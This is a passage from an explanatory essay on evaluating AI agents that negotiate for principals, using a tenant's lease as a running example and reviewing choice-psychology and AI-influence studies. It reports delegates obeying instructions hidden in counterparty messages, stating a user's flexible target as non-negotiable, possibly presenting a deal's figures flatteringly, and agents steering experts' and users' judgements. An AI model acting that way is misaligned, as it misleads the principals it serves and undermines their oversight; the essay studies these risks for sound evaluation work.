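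An evaluator should not assume that a higher-scoring alternative is better for the principal. A blind comparison can test whether it is, by showing the principal both deals without saying which one was signed. The principal then can't reject the alternative because a computer proposed it, or prefer the signed deal because it is signed. But blinding also hides good reasons for keeping the signed deal, such as not wanting to go back to a landlord who has already shaken hands on it.

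The main drawback is that the counterparty has to resume negotiating. Some landlords would be glad to, but others would use the opportunity to ask for more.

### Running the negotiation again

When nobody can ask the landlord, an evaluator can repeat the negotiation with a stand-in and see what deals result. Computing costs are small, so the evaluator can do this dozens of times. Project Deal's parallel markets were re-runs of this kind.

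Re-running the negotiation with the same delegate shows how much of the result was luck. In a classroom exercise described in *DECS 452 Week 6*, course notes from Northwestern University's Kellogg business school, many pairs of people negotiate the same case. Nearly all of them reach agreement, but the agreements vary from pair to pair. Language models vary too, since they choose their words partly at random. When Liu ran two models through the whole benchmark three times each, the share of negotiations that each handled faithfully hardly changed, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. That share is averaged over 1,435 scenarios, so the result of a single negotiation, such as one tenant's lease, could vary much more. Within the benchmark, a figure based on fewer negotiations did vary more. One model obeyed instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages 57% of the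 time in the first run, and 46% and 47% in the other two.

Before seeing the re-runs, the evaluator has to decide how to choose among them. Picking the best of 20 would be unfair to the delegate, because if the same delegate had produced all 21 deals under the same conditions, its original deal would have only a 1 in 21 chance of being the best.

Like the four bundles in Project Deal, re-runs with the same delegate can't reveal a mistake it always makes. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that leading models routinely gave up contested positions after little resistance. A delegate with that tendency might settle at about $1,950 every time, so the tenant would never see D.

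Using a different model helps only if it bargains differently. The 17 models in Liu's benchmark averaged between −0.34 and 0.32 on its surplus scale, well below the rule-based negotiator's 0.70, so a delegate could beat most other models and still get the principal a much worse deal than was available. A model trained to negotiate would be a more demanding comparison. After Hua and colleagues trained a small model this way, 78% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3% before training.

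#### Who plays the landlord

Whoever plays the landlord in a re-run determines which deals are possible, so this role matters more than the choice of delegate. The evaluator can give it to a person, a language model or a program that follows a fixed rule.

When the other side follows a fixed rule, the evaluator knows exactly which deals it would have accepted. The counterparty in SovereignNegotiation-Bench starts with an opening offer and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its limit each time the agent refuses or makes a counter-proposal. It accepts any proposal within that limit. The limit becomes more generous if the agent shares relevant evidence, such as a receipt, or gets the case escalated to a supervisor. To discourage extreme demands, the counterparty ends the negotiation if the agent makes two far-fetched proposals in a row after the first few turns.

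Applied to the lease, such a program might open at $2,050 with the dog and close a third of the gap to $1,900 each time the delegate refuses. Its next five offers would be $2,000, $1,967, $1,944, $1,930 and $1,920. The evaluator would then know that D was available to a delegate that refused five times, or to one that proposed $1,920 at the start.

Fixed rules also let the evaluator change one thing and measure the effect. If the delegate is a rule-based program, the difference between two replays is exactly the effect of the change. If it is a language model, its wording varies from run to run, so the evaluator has to estimate the effect by averaging over many pairs of replays. When Liu repeated the disclosure test with two small language models, the sentence that gave away the limit lowered the surplus by 0.30 for one and 0.32 for the other. These figures count only pairs in which both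 versions ended in a deal and the agent hadn't already revealed the limit on its own.

This precision applies only to the program. A real landlord may be in a hurry, dislike dogs or take offence at a low offer, and Liu did not test human counterparties.

A language model can play a more lifelike landlord, who asks what breed the dog is and worries about the carpets, but it may be too easy to persuade. If models that negotiate for a principal give in easily, a model playing the landlord could do the same and sign leases that a real landlord would refuse. The evaluator can prevent this by having a separate program reject any lease below the landlord's minimum, but then has to know or guess that minimum.

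Human stand-ins are more realistic but much more expensive. They also need a reason to hold out for a higher rent, such as a payment that depends on the rent they get. The actual landlord might agree to negotiate again, but he now knows what the tenant accepted last time. Hua and colleagues built an environment in which a language model, a scripted program or a person can take either side through the same interface. An evaluator could use a similar environment to run many negotiations against a program, then repeat a few with people to check the results.

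#### Keeping the principal's part the same

Re-runs also have to involve the principal as much as the original negotiation did. In October 2026, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* reported on 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models. In some runs, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, with the same games and user preferences, the agent could consult a second language model that played the user and had to approve the final deal.

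Agents with a user got payouts 13.7% higher on average. They held out longer, making 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9, and were more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed limit (17.4% of runs versus 2.9%). In one case, the user had called a figure a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter one, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

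The improvement depended on what the user contributed. When the simulated user answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", payouts were 0.3% lower than with no user. When the user briefed the model at the start and was passive after that, payouts were 7.0% higher. The effect also varied by game and by model. It was largest in a negotiation over a single price, at 35.8%, and close to zero in two games where the players divided several kinds of item. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

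Suppose the tenant left everything to the delegate, which got a surplus of $200, and the evaluator then re-ran the negotiation with a simulated tenant who answered questions. If the average effect applied here, the re-runs would produce a surplus of about $227, almost the same as D's $230. The delegate would wrongly seem to have missed a better deal, because the re-runs had help that it lacked. If the tenant had been closely involved and the re-runs used only a written brief, the comparison would make the delegate look better than it should.

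The easiest solution is to save the tenant's original briefing and reuse it word for word. The agent's later questions are harder to handle, because a new run will raise different ones. Putting them to the tenant would reveal the alternatives as they took shape and spoil the blinding. A simulated tenant based on the saved conversation avoids this, but it may not answer as the real tenant would have. All the users in the study were simulated, so it is also unknown whether real people affect their agents in the same way.

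### A person in the delegate's place

A friend or a professional negotiator could bargain for the same tenant, providing a human alternative like those in the Habermas Machine experiment. This takes hours of the negotiator's time, and a letting agent who haggles every day sets a higher standard than a friend. The evaluator should subtract any fee the negotiator charges from the surplus.

A deal negotiated by a person is not necessarily better than one negotiated by an AI. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 216 people traded chips in groups of three, and the researchers then replayed the same games with AI agents. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, achieved 62%. A program written for the game did best, with up to 80% across versions. Each type played only against its own kind,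 so these figures don't show how a person would have done against the AI's counterparty.

The tenant could also negotiate a lease personally. That lease would show what the tenant gained or lost by delegating, and it would reflect preferences the tenant never managed to put into a briefing. But the tenant would recognise it, so the ranking would no longer be blind. An evaluator can still compare the two leases by rent and terms, or have someone with similar needs negotiate instead.

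### Market prices and no deal

Market prices are the easiest alternatives to collect. An evaluator can look up rents for similar flats within minutes and write a lease at the average. But other people agreed to those rents for other flats, and some of the listed figures will be asking prices that nobody has paid. A $1,900 flat upstairs may have a different owner, or an owner who doesn't allow dogs. Averages also hide a lot of variation, like the gap between the ruby's two prices in Project Deal. An average price is useful for checking that other alternatives are plausible, but it would be a mistake to include it in the comparison as if this landlord had offered it.

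If the flat upstairs is actually available, though, the tenant could rent it instead of signing with this landlord. It is then part of the no-deal option, the only alternative that doesn't need the counterparty's consent.

Making no deal is always feasible, but it can be hard to value because anyone who signs an agreement doesn't find out what would have happened without it. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) faced this problem in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, their study of how well the parties to lawsuits decide whether to settle. Most civil cases never reach trial, and a settled case has no verdict to compare with the settlement. They could therefore study only cases that went to trial and had known earlier offers, and they warn that the results may not apply to settled cases. In the lease example, the tenant's maximum of $2,000 is a guess about how continuing to look would turn out, and every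 surplus in the table depends on it.

Having no deal is also a low standard. A lease at $2,140 with the dog is only $10 a month better, so a delegate that wins this comparison may have done no more than avoid a loss. The comparison matters most when the delegate should have signed nothing. In a tenth of Liu's scenarios, no agreement met the principal's final limit, and the agent could succeed only by walking away. If the alternatives were all signed leases, the test would miss a delegate that made a deal in such a scenario.

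Each side's alternative to a deal also affects the terms they agree on. In the Kellogg exercise, some players privately have a good alternative and others a poor one, and those with a good one get better terms on average. An evaluator who re-runs the lease negotiation should therefore give both sides the alternatives they had the first time. If the tenant had an offer of another flat when the delegate signed but has since lost it, both the re-run and the no-deal option should still include that offer.

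## Choosing which deals to show and what to ask about them

An evaluator who has collected a dozen leases that the landlord would have signed can show the tenant only a few of them. The choice of leases and the form of the question both affect the tenant's answer, and either can shift the result as much as a real difference between two delegates would.

### How many deals, and how far apart

A ranking of n deals gives the order of n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four deals, 15 for six and 45 for ten. A tenant comparing four leases with three terms each has twelve facts to weigh, and most leases have more than three terms. In Project Deal, people ranked four bundles of five or six deals each, which was probably close to the most that anyone will do carefully. Three to five options, including the no-deal option, seems reasonable, though that is a judgement and not a measured limit. Showing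 fewer deals makes it more likely that the delegate's deal comes first by chance, since a tenant who answers at random puts it first half the time with two deals and a quarter of the time with four.

The evaluator can make the leases easier for the tenant to compare by putting them in a table and leaving out every clause they share. Any term that differs has to stay in, even a dull one such as the fee for leaving early. Otherwise the tenant ranks leases that look better or worse than they are.

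Deals can also be too similar to compare reliably. On the figures used earlier, the tenant's monthly surplus is $230 from D, $200 from A, $190 from C and $120 from B. To rank A above C, the tenant would have to know what a shorter lease is worth to them to within $10 a month. Few people do, so even an honest answer on that pair will be close to random. A and B are $80 apart, so the tenant's answer is more likely to reflect a real preference. The evaluator will learn nothing about the delegate by including a lease that costs $300 more than the rest, because every tenant will rank it last.

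The position of the delegate's deal in the range of options also affects what tenants choose. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviews experiments on how the make-up of a set of options changes people's choices. One well-supported finding is the compromise effect, in which adding a more extreme option makes the option that is now in the middle more popular. If an evaluator writes one alternative that is cheaper but stricter than the delegate's lease and another that is more expensive but more flexible, the delegate's lease is always in the middle, which probably leads more tenants to choose it. Over many tenants, the evaluator should build sets in which the delegate's deal is sometimes the cheapest and sometimes the most expensive.

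### Adding one clearly worse deal

Including a deal that nobody would choose on purpose helps catch people who aren't reading. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) showed how much this can matter in *The Limits of Attraction*. They asked about 4,000 web users to choose a television before they could go on reading a web page. One group chose between a $503 model with a picture rating of 8.0 out of 10 and a $350 model rated 5.5. Another group was also offered a $339 model rated 3.5, which had a much worse picture than the $350 model and was only $11 cheaper.

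In the second group, 16% chose the worst television. Frederick and colleagues assumed that these people had clicked at random and that each of the other two models had received as many random clicks, which implies that nearly half the group had not considered the question. The $350 television got 29% of the raw choices without the third model and 28% with it. After they removed the estimated random clicks, its share was 10% without the third model and 23% with it. A tenant choosing a home will pay more attention than someone impatient to read an article, but a principal may pay little attention when comparing deals over a $12 refund they barely remember.

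The corrected figures also show the drawback of the method. Adding a bad television made the $350 model more popular. Researchers call this the attraction effect, and Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) gave the classic demonstration in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose between products such as two six-packs of beer, one at $1.80 with a quality score of 50 and the other at $2.60 with a score of 70. Neither beer was better on both price and quality. Then they added a third beer, for instance one at $1.80 with a score of 40. The first beer beats it outright, because it costs the same and has a higher quality score, but the second does not, because it costs more. An option that one of the others beats outright and another does not is called a decoy.

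Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys, yet the product that beat the decoy gained 9.2 percentage points on average across six kinds of product. This violates regularity, the assumption in most models of choice that adding an option never makes someone more likely to choose one that was already there. Among other explanations, Huber and colleagues suggested that the decoy may widen the range of quality on display, so that a gap of 20 points looks smaller, or that students may make the easy comparison and look no further. Widening the range further did not strengthen the effect, so range can't be the whole explanation.

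Suppose the evaluator shows A, B and C, and adds as an attention check a lease with A's terms but a higher rent of $1,990. A is clearly better than this lease, but B isn't, because it excludes the dog, and C isn't, because it costs more. The check would then pull tenants towards A, the delegate's own deal. In Project Deal, 61% of people preferred the bundle from Opus, the stronger model, where chance would have given 50%, so a pull of nine points would be nearly as large as Opus's whole advantage.

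How much the evaluator should worry about the attraction effect depends on how robust it is, which researchers have disputed since 2014. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies and found the effect in four of the five cases that described every feature only by a number, in two of the five cases that combined numbers with pictures or verbal descriptions, and in none of the 27 studies in which people judged at least one feature by tasting, touching, seeing or reading about it. In one pair of tests, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. Adding a decoy with a 28% chance of $30 raised the share choosing the riskier gamble from 21% to 37%. When the researchers drew the same probabilities as shaded wheels, the share went from 34% to 35%. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) describes 91 further attempts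 to produce the effect. Only 11 produced it reliably, fewer than expected given the sizes of the studies.

Later studies partly restored the effect. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, had people choose from sets of three options, such as apartments. They found the effect in general, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, used pictures. They found attraction when the features differed in amount, such as the volume of a bottle, and the opposite effect when they differed in kind, such as its colour.

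The 2014 failures to reproduce the decoy effect offer an evaluator of deals little reassurance, because a table of rents, terms and fees is very close to the format in which the effect appears most reliably. The dog clause is a qualitative difference, so it may weaken the effect, but evaluators shouldn't count on that. People with firm preferences are harder to sway, and Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that the research on decoys covered only people who were nearly indifferent between the main options. Leases that the principal values almost equally are therefore both the hardest to rank consistently and the easiest for a decoy to reorder.

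The safest attention check is a deal that is worse for the principal than every other deal in the set. This tenant values both the dog and a short commitment, so a 12-month lease without the dog at $2,050 would work. The landlord would gladly sign it, but A, B, C and D all beat it, so it gives the tenant no special reason to favour any of them, though it does widen the range of rents. The evaluator should leave it out when calculating the win rate, because any of the other deals should beat it, and should show the leases in a different order to each tenant.

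In the original set of four, A itself is the decoy. D has the same terms for $30 less, so including A may draw tenants from B and C to D. The evaluator knows in advance that any tenant who reads carefully will prefer D to A, so the evidence against the delegate is that the landlord would have signed D. To find out whether the delegate chose the right terms, the evaluator can ask about A, B and C first and add D afterwards.

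Repeating a question also checks attention, without adding a decoy. Two weeks after the first session, 93 of the students in Huber and colleagues' study made their choices again with the decoys removed. Excluding the few who had picked a decoy, 109 of 541 choices changed. In 69 of these, the student had chosen the product the decoy favoured only when the decoy was there, and the other 40 changes went the opposite way. If the decoy pulled in one direction only, about 80 of the changes, or roughly one choice in seven, were ordinary inconsistency. If a tenant puts A above C on one page and C above A on a later one, the evaluator should count the two as tied.

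### Judging a deal alone or beside others

People can reverse their preference between two deals depending on whether they see them together or one at a time. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report that 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable when they saw the two together. When people rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating.

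Bazerman and colleagues concluded that people judging a single outcome care a good deal about how it compares with what the other person gets, but care more about their own payoff when choosing between outcomes. This matters when the principal can see the other side's share. The participant in Project Deal who wanted to be "thought of as nice" might rate a generous price highly on its own, then rank it below one that favored them more when shown both. A side-by-side comparison may therefore exaggerate how much principals like hard bargaining. This is less of a problem for the tenant, because a lease shows the rent but not what the landlord would have accepted.

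Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. In Hsee (1996), students said what salary they would pay a programmer who had to work in an unfamiliar language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and averaged 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one offered $26,800 to the experienced candidate and $32,700 to the one with good grades. They knew what a good grade was, but without a second candidate they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot.

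Hsee tested this in another experiment by supplying the missing knowledge. Students said what they would pay for a CD changer that held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, or for one that held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Less distortion means better sound.

| What students knew about distortion | How they judged | 5 discs, clearer sound | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that less is better | Both together | $228 | $204 |
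| Only that less is better | One alone | $212 | $256 |
| The best and worst on the market | Both together | $222 | $186 |
| The best and worst on the market | One alone | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, the reversal disappeared. This is good evidence for the explanation, though *Explaining how preferences change across joint versus separate evaluation* (Bazerman and colleagues, 1999) reviews three rival accounts. Most of the experiments compared only two options. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found that a third option changed the reversal, so the effect may differ in size, or perhaps in direction, with four leases.

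The tenant can easily judge the dog clause alone, because a lease either allows the dog or doesn't. A $900 fee for leaving early is harder to judge alone. It may hardly affect the tenant's opinion of the lease, but it may decide the ranking if another lease has a $300 fee. A delegate that accepted a high exit fee in return for permission to keep the dog would therefore do better with a principal who sees only that lease than with one who sees several.

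Small extras can mislead in the same way. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people tend to average the parts of a package when they see it alone and to add them up when they compare packages, so a mildly good extra can lower the rating of a strong package seen alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, but the order reversed when people saw both sets. If the delegate also obtained free use of a slightly shabby shared laundry room, the tenant might think less of the lease when judging it alone.

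Judging deals side by side is better for finding out which one serves the principal, because people notice terms they would otherwise miss. Judging a single deal is closer to what happens when a delegate returns with one signed lease, and to how the tenant will live with it. An evaluator who uses single judgements should give the range for any unfamiliar term, for example that exit fees on similar leases run from nothing to two months' rent.

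Any range the evaluator quotes has to be accurate, since it strongly affects the answers. Hsee and colleagues asked students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on one exam score. When students knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating was 5.13 for a score of 1,100 and 5.84 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30. An evaluator who quoted too narrow a range of exit fees would make a small difference in fees look serious.

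### Rating, ranking or choosing one

After showing the deals side by side, the evaluator can ask the principal to choose one or to rank them all. Choosing one is the quickest and the most like an ordinary decision. If a tenant chooses one of four leases, the evaluator learns the tenant's preference in three of the six possible pairs, since the winner beats each of the others. A full ranking gives all six, which matters when the evaluator has only a few principals, and the statistical models for rankings can use every pair. But a strict ranking forces the tenant to order leases they think are equal, so the evaluator should allow ties.

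Neither method shows how large the differences are. D beats A by $30 a month and C beats B by $70, but each is a single step in the ranking. Ratings from 1 to 7 give some idea of size and let the tenant mark two leases as equally good. But one person's 5 may be another's 6, so the evaluator should compare ratings given by the same person and be wary of averages across people.

Money gives a clearer measure of how much better one deal is than another. The evaluator can ask at what rent C would be exactly as good as A. By the figures above, this tenant should say $2,010, so C at $2,020 is $10 too expensive. This question works well for a principal who is comfortable with such sums. The answers can contradict the ranking, though, because people often order options differently when they price them than when they choose between them. Hsee and colleagues note this conflict and list a similar one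 between choosing what to accept and choosing what to reject. An evaluator should therefore not ask some tenants which lease they would sign and others which they would rule out, and then pool the answers.

| What the evaluator wants to know | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Did the delegate choose the right terms? | A ranking of several deals side by side, with ties allowed |
| Which of two delegates do principals prefer, when time is short? | A choice of one deal |
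| How much does a difference matter? | Ratings side by side, or the rent that would make two leases equal |
| Would the principal have accepted this deal if the delegate had asked? | "Would you sign this?", one deal at a time |

Someone who wants answers to more than one of these can ask several questions, but the judgements of single deals have to come before any ranking, because a tenant who has ranked four leases can no longer judge any of them alone.

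### When all the deals are bad

A ranking shows which of the displayed deals the principal prefers, but not whether they endorse it. Suppose another delegate, working for the same tenant with the same landlord, signs a 12-month lease at $2,170 that allows the dog. The evaluator shows it beside three other deals that the landlord would also sign.

| Deal | Rent | Tenant's maximum | Tenant's surplus |
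|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, dog (the delegate's) | $2,170 | $2,150 | −$20 |
| 6 months, dog | $2,260 | $2,210 | −$50 |
| 12 months, no dog | $2,060 | $2,000 | −$60 |
| 6 months, no dog | $2,130 | $2,060 | −$70 |

The delegate's lease ranks first, but the tenant would be better off not signing it. A delegate that got this result for a hundred tenants could have a win rate of 100% and leave every one of them worse off. Ranking can just as easily make a good deal look bad. In the original set, B came last, but it is worth $120 a month more to the tenant than having no deal.

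Adding the no-deal option to the ranking solves both problems, because it separates the deals the tenant would accept from those they would not. The no-deal option would rank first in the table above and below B in the original set. The evaluator has to describe it as fully as the leases, for example as "Stay in your present flat at $1,900 until March and keep looking", because "None of these" is too vague for the tenant to weigh against a lease.

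The evaluator can also ask of each deal, "Would you sign this?" The answers can add to the ranking. A tenant might be willing to sign all four leases, in which case ranking the delegate's lease second is only a mild criticism. A tenant might also refuse the lease they ranked first. If someone ranks the no-deal option above A but says they would sign A, they may have misread one of the questions or be nearly indifferent, and the evaluator should ask which.

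Asking this about only the delegate's lease would reveal which lease was the delegate's. The evaluator can instead ask it about every lease, showing each on its own page in random order, and then show them all together for the ranking. Tenants remember earlier leases when they judge later ones, so only the first lease each tenant sees is judged without comparison. For this reason, Hsee and colleagues describe judging alone and judging side by side as two ends of a continuum. With enough tenants, the evaluator can analyse the first answers separately.

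A refusal can be ambiguous too. Lang describes evidence that people are less likely to buy a product when they see it alone, because they want to look at others first. A tenant who says no to the first lease may mean "not until I've seen more". The question should rule that out by asking, "If the landlord would sign only this lease, and you had to decide today, would you sign it or stay where you are?" Agreeing to a hypothetical lease is also easier than signing a real one, and wording alone can't correct for this.

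### Making the answers count

Project Deal's rankings had no stakes, which is a common weakness in research on choice. Lang examined 460 tests of 15 effects, published in marketing journals over more than 40 years, and found that their most serious lack of realism was that people's choices had no economic consequences. Hypothetical answers can misrepresent what people would pay and how often they would buy. Real consequences might not remove every distortion, since researchers have also found the attraction and compromise effects in real purchases.

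The usual remedy in experimental economics is to carry out some of the answers, chosen at random. The evaluator could tell the tenant in advance that the lease they choose has a one in ten chance of replacing the one the delegate made. If that happened, a tenant who had carelessly chosen B over A would lose $80 a month, or $960 over the year. The expected loss is $96, which is enough to make most people read the leases again.

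The rule for which answer gets carried out has to match the question. If the evaluator carries out only the tenant's first choice, the tenant has no reason to think about the order of the rest. For a full ranking, the evaluator can draw two options at random and carry out whichever the tenant ranked higher. Every place in the ranking then matters, and putting a worse lease above a better one can never help the tenant. For "would you sign this?", the evaluator draws one lease. The tenant gets that lease if they said yes to it and the no-deal option if they said no, so a tenant who says yes out of politeness risks getting a lease they don't want.

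These rules work as intended only if people answer each question as though it were the only one. They might not, because an obviously poor option in one question may influence how they answer another. Showing each tenant few questions and leaving out the decoys both reduce this risk.

A more serious obstacle is that the landlord signed only A, and neither the tenant nor the evaluator can impose B on him. His surplus is $50 a month under A, $30 under B and $20 under D, and if the draw produces the no-deal option, he loses a tenant he thought he had. So he has to agree beforehand to honour every option in the set, at the stated odds. Without his consent, the promise to the tenant is false, and a tenant who suspects this has no more reason to answer carefully than if the question were hypothetical.

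The landlord's consent is also useful evidence. If he agrees, without payment, to be bound by D whenever the draw selects it, the evaluator no longer has to guess whether he would have signed it. His refusal is less informative, because D could cost him $360 over the year and he might refuse it now even though he would have accepted it during the bargaining. The evaluator could offer to make up the difference, but then he would have no reason to refuse even E, the $1,850 lease that he would never have signed. Paying for his consent would therefore give the tenant's choice real stakes, but the consent would no longer be evidence that the alternative was available.

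For alternatives that differ only in price, the evaluator can provide the deal without the landlord's agreement. If the tenant chooses D and the draw selects it, the tenant keeps lease A and the evaluator pays them $30 a month. This gives the tenant what D would have given, and the landlord still receives $1,950. The evaluator can't do this for the dog or the length of the lease, which only the landlord can grant.

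## Hiding the delegate's deal and keeping its report apart

Once the evaluator has chosen the leases and the question, the tenant has to rank the leases without knowing which one the delegate signed or what the delegate says about it. One reason to hide the source is that some principals distrust AI, and their reluctance may grow as the AI does more on its own. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) picked AI advisers for new tasks and could decline them all. They declined in 12% of choices when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would write a draft and 38% when it would act for them.

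### People defend choices they did not make

A tenant who knows the source might also defend the lease because it seems to be their own. Psychologists have studied a related effect called choice blindness, in which people don't notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for an option they rejected, and then explain why they chose that option. In the original 2005 experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

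Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same deception with text. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to pick the better of two AI responses in 20 short conversations. AI companies collect many of the preferences they use to train language models this way. After half of the choices, a new page showed participants the response they had picked and asked for their reasons. On four of these pages per person, 200 in all, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

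Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps. Their explanations for swapped responses were as long as those for responses they had actually chosen, and took as long to write. One participant compared two responses to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and chose the one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

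The figure of 91% probably overstates how many people the trick fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's explanation said outright that this was not the response they had picked, and some explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped one. Some awareness of the swaps was shown by 40% of participants. Nine of them described the trick in a later questionnaire, although they had not objected to any of their own swaps. Preferences between the responses may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In earlier experiments on moral attitudes, where people have firmer views, participants caught between a third and a half of the swaps.

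Nobody swaps the tenant's lease, so applying this to deals is an inference. But a tenant who hears "this is the lease your delegate got you" is in much the same position as someone who reads "you selected this response", because both are looking at what seems to be the result of their own decision. The tenant may then find reasons to like the lease that they would not have found under a neutral label. The effect can also last. Wu cites experiments in which people who were given the wrong face preferred it in later choices, so an early reveal might affect every answer after it.

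Wu's participants could not look back at the other response while they explained their choice. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping all four leases on the page, showing the tenant their ranking and asking them to confirm it. A tenant can give fluent reasons without having a firm preference, and the least reliable reasons will probably come from close choices, such as A against C, which are only $10 a month apart for this tenant.

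Using a language model in the tenant's place would not remove the need to hide the source. Wu told 15 models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other response, and nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. The models gave way much more often when Wu named their choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The median rate was 91% across the 13 models with clean data. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models as search agents and found that they favoured some sources over others even when the items met the same requirements, and sometimes chose items that met them less well. Controlled experiments confirmed that the source's identity alone affected their choices.

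### What the delegate's argument can do

A delegate can use its report to argue for the deal as well as describe it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of how far an agent's arguments sway people who are good at judging them. The full paper, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, describes how 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The specialists had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to extend or end the programme.

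The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, such as which measure of productivity to use. For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, explains that the agent had a hidden instruction to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

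The specialists took the agent's side 86% of the time, where 50% would be expected if it had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the figure for each decision:

| Decision | Share who took the agent's side |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| How to compare farms | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate should cover | 81% |

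When Herdagdelen and colleagues later asked the specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. A tenant who has read the delegate's report could likewise repeat its reasons and sincerely believe they were the tenant's own, and an evaluator who asked only afterwards could not tell whether they were.

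The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of the specialists recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it did not. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points after adjustment, with a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, notes that the p-value is 0.037 without the adjustment and that both figures come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. According to Obozrevatel, the researchers attribute the weaker influence to the specialists having, by then, a numerical estimate and a threshold to compare it with.

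That is encouraging for a blind comparison, in which the tenant also has figures to compare. But the agent's leanings across all the decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. One likely reason is that the earlier decisions had changed the estimate itself. A delegate could influence a tenant's figures in the same way. If it negotiated one free month on a lease at $1,950 a month, it could report the rent as $1,788, the average over the year, while the other leases showed the full monthly payment. Someone other than the delegate should therefore fill in the table that the tenant sees.

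TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's judgement. The objection is fair, because every option in the study was defensible and an analyst with no strong view had good reason to accept a sensible case for one of them. But the delegate will make the best case for whatever it signed. If readers would also have accepted the case for a different lease, their agreement gives an evaluator little evidence that this lease suits them.

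A delegate's report could have a smaller effect than 86% suggests. The specialists spent about an hour working with the agent, while a tenant might skim a report in two minutes. Herdagdelen and colleagues also deliberately made the agent's leanings strong, and studied one task with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to KIberblick, they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

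*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) comes closer to the tenant's task because its participants ranked options. An AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned to it, regardless of what the participant thought, partly by comparing options selectively and choosing which criteria to stress. Participants' rankings moved further towards the AI's when it used personal context, even though this added no new evidence and participants noticed the personalisation. Their ratings of how trustworthy, competent and correct the AI was did not change, so asking tenants whether they trusted the report would not show whether it had influenced them. Matching the participant's conversational style had no statistically significant effect. A delegate's report is likely to contain this kind of personal context, since the delegate knows details such as the dog's name and the tenant's route to work.

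Giving the tenant a financial stake in the ranking may not solve the problem either. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. When an AI offered deliberately wrong suggestions, people said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

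### What gives the delegate's deal away

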